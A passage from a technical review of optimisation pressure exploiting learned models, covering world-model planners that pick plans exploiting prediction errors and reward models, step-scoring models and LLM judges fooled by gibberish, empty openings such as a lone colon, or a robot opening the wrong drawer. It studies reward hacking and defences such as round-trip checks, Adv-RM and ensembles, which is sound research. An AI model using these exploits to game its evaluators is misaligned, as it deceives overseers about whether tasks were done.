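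|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 12 of 165 | 7% |
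| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0 of 50 | 0% |

The lowest non-zero rates may partly reflect chance, since a plan that barely reaches the goal in one round can miss it in the next. But chance does not explain the losses on Wall and Cube, where the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful plan it replaced in every case Tian and colleagues could compare (61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube). The exploitability theorem proves only that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, whereas in these cases an ordinary search moved from the better plan to the worse one.

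A second measurement shows how this happens. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10 on Wall, the difference in true cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference. By round 20 it was 44% as large, so the planner was choosing mainly on model error.

Lower prediction error on ordinary data did not prevent this. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some of the TwoRoom model's internal statistics, its error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the cross-entropy method's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

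### Why novelty scores and action limits fell short

A planner could reject bad plans if they looked unusual. Tian and colleagues took problems the planner had already solved and tested whether various scores could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. The table gives each score's AUROC, where 50% is chance.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
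| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |
| Largest planned action | 61% | 50% |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 63% | 56% |

Scores based on predicted states failed because the planner had selected those states for their closeness to an ordinary goal image. On Wall, all but one of the bad plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real camera frame would be, as did 95% of the bad plans on Cube. The predicted future looked normal, but the planned actions would not produce it, and a detector that uses only the predicted future cannot detect this mismatch.

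Limiting the actions helped only where bad plans relied on extreme ones. Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range in the training data, similar to V-JEPA 2's limit on arm movements. On Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 37% and success rose from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%, because the limit ruled out some good plans. On Cube, where only 3% of actions had been outside the range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

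### The round-trip check

The mismatch between actions and predicted states can serve as a warning. In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) use an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers which action led from one state to the next. Their planner applies it to the predicted states and adds to a plan's cost when the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. They report better planning across four world models and six tasks. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) similarly uses consistency between actions and states, and reports higher success on two sets of robot tasks without extra training.

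Tian and colleagues had to modify the idea because their world models predict only one state for every five actions. The start and end points of a walk determine the total displacement, but not the individual steps. On TwoRoom, a network given two successive states predicted the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but did no better on the individual actions than predicting their average. The round-trip check therefore compares only the sums.

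Let ẑ[t] be the predicted state before block t, s(a[t]) the sum of the actions planned for that block, and g the inverse-dynamics model. The mismatch for a plan is

r(a) = the average over blocks of ‖g(ẑ[t], ẑ[t+1]) − s(a[t])‖²,

and the planner minimises

predicted cost + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r(a).

Here σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted costs and the mismatches among the current candidates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If σ_c is 0.2, σ_r is 4 and β is 1, each unit of mismatch adds 0.05 to a plan's cost. A bad plan whose predicted cost is 0.1 lower than a good plan's then ranks below the good plan if its mismatch is more than 2 units higher. The check only has to make bad plans less attractive than good ones for the same problem, without deciding whether any particular plan is bad.

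The check raised success for all seven planners with adversarial rates of 14% or more, though Tian and colleagues found only five of the gains statistically significant.

| World model and task | Planner | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 39% | 76% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 71% | 75% |
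| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 64% | 79% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 37% | 41% |

For the cross-entropy method on Wall, the check also lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It required no change to the world model and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the cases Tian and colleagues measured. Checking individual actions instead of their sum raised success on Wall to only 64%, and stopping the search at its best round gave 56%. An ensemble, in which the planner avoids plans on which five differently trained predictors disagree, reached 61%.

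The gain on Reacher is probably small because forces on a jointed arm don't simply add up, so their sum is a weaker predictor of how the arm will move. The check can also reject good plans. It lowered the success rate of five of the six planners with adversarial rates of 8% or less, in one case from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend not using it on such planners, so a developer has to measure the adversarial rate before deciding whether to use the check.

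Even with the check, the search still favours plans that exploit errors, because the planner now looks for plans that score well on both networks. Doubling the search on Wall from 30 rounds to 60 lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%. Some of the additional failures may be bad plans that satisfy the inverse-dynamics model, although Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation. Success on Cube and TwoRoom hardly changed with the longer search.

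Other researchers apply the same kind of consistency during training. *FICReg* describes training an inverse-dynamics model on real transitions, freezing it and using it to judge the world model's predictions. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare the consequences of actions taken with those of alternatives, and reports lower real planning error on several tasks. *Self-Improving World Models via Asymmetric Forward-Inverse Consistency* argues for such training because a world model has to be reliable for bad actions as well as good ones. A planner compares many bad actions before choosing a plan, and an error about any of them can change its choice.

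### The wrong labels on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the high rates on Wall to a fault in the released training data. Each unit of action moved the agent two units in the camera frames but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both scales, so it predicted that actions would change the agent's position by half the true distance. The planner therefore chose actions that were too large.

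Further training on positions corrected with the simulator raised success from 39% to 82% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. To check that the extra training alone was not the cause, Tian and colleagues repeated it with the original labels on 50 problems. Success was 42%, compared with 84% with the corrected labels. Most of this improvement had already come from using the round-trip check, without anyone knowing about the fault.

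The rate of 52% therefore should not be taken as typical of world models trained on correct data. The fault affected the planner far more than it affected the model's error on held-out data, which had looked normal because those data contained the same wrong labels. Tian and colleagues report no comparable fault for Cube or Reacher, where the cross-entropy method still had rates of 16% and 47%.

### Planning with gradients

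LeCun's proposed agent could plan by following gradients through its world model, which is much faster than sampling thousands of plans. He is also a co-author of Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which investigates why such planners often fail. They measured the gap

Δ = distance to the goal after executing the plan − distance predicted by the world model.

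On 50 PointMaze problems with DINO-WM, the gradient planner steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the real one, so the gap between them grew. The cross-entropy method reduced both and left almost no gap.

Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations. Gradient steps might lead to states missing from the training data, where the model is inaccurate. Or the predicted cost might change so irregularly with the actions that the planner gets stuck in small dips that do not exist in reality.

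To test whether missing data were the main problem, Agrawal and colleagues ran the planner's own action sequences in the simulator, recorded the outcomes and trained the model on them. Success rose on PointMaze but not on PushT or Wall, and the gap on PointMaze did not shrink. Plots for PushT showed that the retrained model's predicted cost surface was almost as irregular as before. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone will not make gradient planning work. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a single pass over 500 to 6,000 trajectories per task. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had prevented exploitation of a reward model by collecting new feedback throughout training.

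The second explanation suggested adversarial training. Let f be the world model, and let z, a and z′ be a state, an action and the next state from the training data. Training minimises

the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where the maximum covers small changes δ_z to the state and δ_a to the action. An algorithm takes one gradient step to find changes that increase the prediction error, then adjusts the model to predict the original next state anyway. This needs no simulator. It produced a smoother cost surface with a wider basin around the best plan, reduced the gap and raised success on every task in the table.

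| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

With 50 problems per task, the six-point lead over the cross-entropy method on PointMaze is a difference of three problems. The improvement over the original gradient planner is much larger, and the adversarially trained version took about a tenth as long as the cross-entropy method.

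This method trains the model against small changes, an approach whose limits for image classifiers are well known. It assumes that the next state stays nearly the same when the state and action change slightly. Agrawal and colleagues found that larger changes to the state could make planning worse. The method can remove false dips near familiar data, but it does not teach the model what happens after actions unlike any in the data.

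### Why the cross-entropy method looked safe

Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap for the cross-entropy method in PointMaze. Tian and colleagues also found no exploitation there. In their experiment, the adversarial rate was 0% and the final plan solved all 50 problems. Both teams used DINO-WM and a search with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues' high adversarial rates for the same method come from other environments, so they don't conflict with Agrawal and colleagues' result.

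The success rates on Wall differ mainly because of replanning. Agrawal and colleagues' planner planned up to ten times per problem, executing only the start of each plan before observing the environment again. With this setup, the cross-entropy method succeeded on 82% of problems. Tian and colleagues' 39% comes from executing one complete plan after 30 rounds of search. Success was 88% when they used the benchmark's own procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds, and allowed a second plan. Adding the round-trip check raised that by only one percentage point. On Cube, however, the check raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%, so a second attempt does not always make up for a bad search.

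The kind of model error probably matters too. The cross-entropy method returns the average of 30 good candidates, so a narrow dip in predicted cost has little influence unless many candidates fall into it. A gradient planner can follow the slope into such a dip. The wrong labels on Wall affected every large action in the same way, so sampling more plans would not average out the error. This would explain why the cross-entropy method resisted the errors on PointMaze but not those on Wall, although neither team tested this explanation directly.

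### Blocking gradients through states

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the speed of gradient-based planning while removing the most exploitable gradients. Its planner, GRASP, treats the intermediate states of a plan as variables to adjust along with the actions. A penalty pushes each state towards the one that the world model predicts from the previous state and action. The predictions can then run in parallel instead of one after another.

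This freedom creates a new way to exploit the model. Psenka and colleagues used the gradient to make very small changes to states far from the goal. The world model then predicted that doing nothing for one step would bring the agent to the goal. The altered states resemble the slightly altered photographs that fool image classifiers.

GRASP therefore uses only how a prediction would change with the action, not how it would change with the input state. It also adds random noise to the states and rewards each predicted state for being close to the goal. On PushT plans of 40 steps, blocking the state gradients raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. The protection is partial, because every 100 steps GRASP briefly returns to ordinary gradient planning through the whole sequence. Without this phase, success fell to 1.6%.

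Psenka and colleagues measured success inside the learned world model, not in the simulator. In their tests, GRASP was better at finding actions that the model predicted would reach the goal, especially in long plans. At 60 steps, it succeeded on 26.2% of problems, compared with 7.2% for the cross-entropy method. But Tian and colleagues' bad plans would also have counted as successes by this measure, so the experiment doesn't show how often GRASP's plans would work when executed.

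### An attacker who alters the camera image

Robustness to an outside attacker is a separate problem. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) made small changes to camera images so that a planner would start from the wrong state. The attacks worked on a version of DINO-WM whose predictor was trained with Agrawal and colleagues' adversarial method. Training predictors on attacked images also did little to protect them and lowered performance on ordinary images.

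Rathbun and colleagues prove that a better predictor can't always fix this weakness. If the encoder gives two different situations the same internal state, no predictor can be right about both. Adversarial training of the encoder restored most of the lost performance in their planning tests. But a planner that exploits its own model starts from an unaltered image and chooses actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. A better encoder would not necessarily prevent this, so developers have to test for both weaknesses.

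### From goal images to open-ended tasks

In all of these tasks, someone else specifies the goal, usually as an image. The planner can exploit errors in the predicted consequences of its actions, but it doesn't have to judge whether the goal is good. An agent such as LeCun's would also rely on learned judgements of value. In Byrnes's example of an agent that plays a strange film to itself, the world model could predict everything correctly and the agent would still choose badly, because the error is in the frozen score. An adversarial rate measured on Wall can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

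Measuring the rate also requires restarting from the same state. Tian and colleagues executed up to 30 versions of a plan from exactly the same position, which nobody could do with a plan to reorganise a hospital. Replanning is similarly limited when an action cannot be undone. An agent on the wrong side of a simulated wall can observe its new position and try the door again, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot recover it by making a better plan.

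The round-trip check depends on a close relation between actions and successive states. An inverse-dynamics model can infer how far an agent moved from its positions before and after. It could infer much less about an email from the manager's approval that followed, because many different emails could have led to the same decision, so it would have little to compare with the plan.

Open-ended agents also have far more actions to choose from. In Boney and colleagues' experiments, exploitation was absent with one control and severe with six, which suggests that adding controls can make it worse. But the reactor's planner exploited its model with only three controls, so the number of controls does not reliably predict how severe exploitation will be. A more capable agent might also have a much more accurate world model, or test a doubtful step before committing to the rest of a plan. Experiments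 in simulated mazes cannot show whether these differences would make exploitation more or less severe overall.

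## Experiments with reward models for language models and robots

Exploitation is harder to measure in language models than in simulated planners, because no simulator can record how good an essay is and people cannot judge every output of a long training run.

### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true value.

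The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let D be the KL divergence from the starting policy and d its square root. If the starting policy's average score is zero, the gold score closely follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α determines how much optimisation gains early on, and β how quickly further optimisation loses it. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from the number of candidates:

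D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 3.2 for 64 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for only up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates, and loses its whole gain at 16, which would take about 24 million candidates, more than all but a few developers would draw. Reinforcement learning can reach large divergences more easily, because doubling the number of training steps roughly quadruples the divergence, whereas doubling the number of candidates adds only about 0.7. But it also needs more divergence for the same effect, so a given divergence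 does not represent the same optimisation pressure in both methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might learn to score longer answers higher, no matter how long they get. They did not test this explanation directly.

The gold model is also imperfect, and the experiment measures only how far the proxy's scores depart from the gold model's, not how far the gold model's depart from people's judgements. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidate answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which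 the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation: β fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas making four passes through the same data left it unchanged.

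Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger, more capable policy did not seem to find the proxy's errors sooner. They cautioned that neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and that their curves might not hold for a policy that was.

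The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so stopping the run early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warned that this finding might depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the stages' distances sum to d. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' experience that fresh comparisons prevent exploitation, but Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

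### How much more data helps

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in algorithms that have no separate reward model and instead adjust a policy directly to fit a set of comparisons. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, which the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Correcting for the length of answers changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimisation.

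Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the largest permitted divergence and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, then the average gain in true value is at most

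σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

In the most favourable case, with p = 1 and no limit on divergence, the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and at most 5.2σ with 300,000. Using 500 times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew approximately with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for its square root), so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse.

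Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theorem supports this as a limit on useful optimisation, but it does not predict when optimising against a real proxy will start to do harm. The proof that the limit is nearly attainable uses an ideal proxy, whose score equals the expected true value given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers the average true value.

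### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Averages over ordinary answers show little about the worst input a search could find. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for such inputs to a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models recognise better answers. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score. Before scoring, they applied a fixed transformation that turned the language model's text into strings without ordinary meaning, so the search took place outside natural language. The search used only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients.

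The experiments used two versions of the transformation and two reward models, the top-ranked one built on Llama and another built on Qwen. For each of 100 prompts, eight optimised texts were scored and compared with an answer from GPT-5.

| Text | Llama model, average score | Share above GPT-5 | Qwen model, average score | Share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
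| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimised gibberish, version A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, version B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The texts consisted of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages, many repeated over and over. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 26 points means a person would prefer GPT-5's answer less than once in 100 billion comparisons.

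Unfamiliar text generally scored poorly. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and so did the transformed text before training. In version B, the transformed text initially averaged −18.15 on the Llama reward model, and only 1.1% of it outscored GPT-5. A developer who tested this reward model on random gibberish would have concluded that it handled such text correctly. The search found exceptions that this test would almost certainly miss, as happened with Hein and colleagues' classifiers trained on random noise.

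The exceptions can also depend on details that a shorter search would miss. In version A, cutting the texts from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered their average score on the Llama model from above +30 to about +7. Kwa and colleagues' search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing comparable in an older reward model. That model may have been sounder, or the search may have been too weak.

Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and found very large errors in a leading reward model using only its scores. An ordinary training run starts from readable text and has no such transformation, so it might not reach these errors.

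### Models that score reasoning steps

In mathematics, researchers can check the final answer, so they don't need a gold model. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested such models from two families, Skywork and Qwen, in *Reward Under Attack*. Skywork's models estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the solution's score. Qwen's model checks each step for mistakes, and the lowest step score is the solution's score.

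Tiwari and colleagues first used gradients to search for a short sequence of tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. With 100 tokens, the smaller Skywork model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the score of flawed solutions to the following year's problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The search was much less effective on the larger Skywork model, whose score reached only 0.35. It failed on Qwen's model, whose score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

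They then trained a small language model by reinforcement learning with the step scores as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork model as the reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy trained against Qwen's model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

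The sentence contains no mistake, so it gets the maximum score from a model that scores solutions by their mistakes. This may also explain why the gradient search failed. That search could only add tokens to a flawed solution, so the mistakes remained, and the worst step determined the score. Reinforcement learning could omit the solution entirely. Resistance to one kind of search therefore does not imply resistance to another, even if the failed search used the model's gradients.

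Tests on ordinary text can mislead in the same way. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores from Qwen's model and the larger Skywork model by at most 0.02 on average. But when Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions from the policy trained against the smaller Skywork model, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The policy had scored 0.25 before training, so 43% of the gain depended on style. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used Skywork models of different sizes. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy had barely improved.

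AIME problems are probably too hard for such a small policy, whatever reward it is trained on. The low accuracy therefore shows that training raised the score without teaching the policy to solve the problems, but it doesn't show that the policy lost much ability.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Another kind of evaluator is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict, sometimes with reasons. Yulai Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), gave such judges answers with no content. GPT-4o accepted responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. Reward models trained for judging usually did better, but most still had substantial error rates.

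Openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step" also worked. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports error rates of up to 80–90% for these trivial answers. It also describes a policy that learned to exploit the weakness during reinforcement learning and ended up producing little more than such openings.

The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen's model ended up producing almost the same sentence, even though one evaluator scored steps for mistakes and the other judged whether a whole answer was correct. Training probably finds this kind of opening easily because language models already begin many solutions with it, so the policy only has to learn to stop there.

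Wrongly accepting an empty answer is a simple error, and developers can add known examples to a test. Predicting which errors a policy will find next is harder with a fixed test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several groups had already distinguished a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark from the performance of a policy trained with that model.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

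Some reward models for robots score videos of attempts by how well they follow a written instruction. A developer might trust such a model if its scores separate successes from failures and if the robot succeeds more often after training. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that neither check detects.

In Luo and colleagues' main task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, also gives high scores to many attempts that open the upper drawer. Luo and colleagues trained two policies in simulation, one on Robometer's scores and the other on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, and then ran both on a physical arm.

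| Policy | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the physical arm | Wrong drawer on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect in simulation. Success rose by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

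Robometer had looked accurate because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to recognise. On the initial policy's attempts, its AUROC was 85% for separating successes from all failures, but only 54%, close to chance, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures.

The wrong-drawer failures could increase even though Robometer scored them slightly lower on average (0.61) than successes (0.64), because both scored above the average for all attempts (0.32). If every attempt received the average reward for its outcome, the best policy under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, with both replacing attempts that had achieved little. When optimisation is weak enough, any outcome that scores above the average of the attempts it can replace becomes more common.

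Luo and colleagues tested this rule on another task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube on a block beside a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack directly replaced a correct one. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. They rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The rule gave the right direction in all nine studies, including seven predicted in advance.

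Checking the rule takes only 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for a training run. But someone has to label the attempts, which requires thinking of the wrong-drawer category beforehand. The check also cannot assess a failure that the initial policy never produces. It would have helped little with the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, because almost none of the initial text scored well.

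Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward in simulation. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not mention to its original position, rendered the video frames again and scored the new frames. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then showed no progress in the new frames. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The correction requires a simulator that can move objects back and an instruction that names everything the robot should move.

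### Which exploits arise in ordinary training

The best-documented exploits in ordinary training are in readable text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes excessive length, flattery and attractive formatting as the most common kind. They occur in reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose standard objective includes a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had also seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Such answers resemble the reward model's training data, and raters may have liked similar ones, so the fault can lie partly in the judgements the model learned from. Opening the wrong drawer is also a familiar outcome, since the initial policy already did so in 14% of attempts.

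An optimised anomaly has to be unlike the training data, but it can still be readable. The Adv-RM attack, for instance, produces readable anomalies. The sentence that fooled Qwen's step-scoring model is ordinary English, but it is very unusual as a complete solution to a mathematics problem, and it obviously solves nothing. It therefore comes close to an optimised anomaly, and it arose in a training run that had no attacker. Tiwari and colleagues do not report whether they used a KL penalty. A penalty might not have prevented it, because a language model may quite often begin a solution with this sentence, and the only improbable part would be stopping there.

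A KL penalty would greatly reduce the net reward for gibberish. Suppose the reference model gave each token of a 2,048-token text a probability of one in 100,000. A policy that always produced this text would have a divergence of about 23,600 from the reference, so a reward gain of 26 points would outweigh the penalty only if the coefficient were below about 0.0011. The penalty would be smaller for repetitive text, because language models assign a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared many times. A policy could also keep the penalty small by producing gibberish only rarely, which is how it can exploit a heavy-tailed reward despite a KL penalty.

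Training without a KL penalty is not unusual in research, as Gao and colleagues' experiments show. But Zhang and colleagues also transformed the text, so a policy could produce gibberish without first moving away from fluent language. None of these experiments shows a policy moving from readable answers to gibberish under a KL penalty. Researchers could test whether this can happen by repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment without the transformation and with several penalty strengths.

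## Trials of methods that harden the evaluator

Before optimising against a reward model, a developer can search for answers the model overrates, label them as bad and retrain it on them. However, these answers come without known labels, unlike the slightly altered photographs used to harden image classifiers.

### Training on answers that fooled the model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to supply the missing labels. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores poorly. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let T be the average R₁ of ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer earns

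R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and
R₁ − C otherwise,

where the constant C ensures that answers below the threshold always earn less. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.5 on both models earns −13.5, while one that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21.5.

Adv-RM keeps the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pairs each with an above-average ordinary answer, and labels the ordinary one as better. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

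The attack had worked well on leading reward models that had not been hardened. Human judges who did not know where the answers came from confirmed that a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of sampled pairs. Two Nvidia models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, had done so in 83% and 79% of pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning, run for three times the usual number of steps, caused this error in the same three models in only 18–24% of pairs. The Skywork model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model text without punctuation.

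Bukharin and colleagues then trained chatbots with hardened reward models of 8 billion parameters. These chatbots stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many training steps as chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold model, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The hardened model's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary one, so a developer who looked only at this benchmark would have missed most of the difference.

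The second model's errors can also produce wrong labels. Because λ is large, the search can succeed by finding a good answer that the second model underrates. The human judges did not confirm about a fifth of the pairs for the Nvidia models, though they may have considered the two answers in some of those pairs equally good. The attack's failure after two rounds is also limited evidence of robustness, because the same attack had supplied the training examples.

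### What disagreement between models can detect

Ensembles also rely on disagreement between models. A developer trains several reward models with different random seeds or data, then trains the policy on their average score, often minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In 2023, Thomas Coste and Jacob Eisenstein each tested such ensembles with colleagues. According to Bukharin and colleagues, these and later studies found that ensembles slow the exploitation of reward models but do not prevent it.

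Disagreement between models can reveal an anomaly because the training comparisons barely constrain scores on unfamiliar answers, so each model may extrapolate differently. If three models score a strange answer 9, 1 and −4, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 5.4. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives −3.4, so optimisation no longer favours the answer.

Shared errors survive this treatment. If every member has learned to overrate length, for example, all of them will agree about a very long bad answer. Suppose that each member's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the average over K members then has variance

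σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more members cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². The expected variance between members is (1 − ρ)σ², which excludes the shared part, so penalising disagreement cannot remove the shared part.

Bukharin and colleagues used a gold model to measure the correlation between disagreement and answer quality. It was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers produced by Adv-RM. Penalising disagreement may therefore add mostly noise until the policy starts producing unusual answers. The correlation is stronger for Adv-RM's answers partly because Adv-RM rewarded low scores from the second model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that both models overrate.

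### Protection that does not carry over

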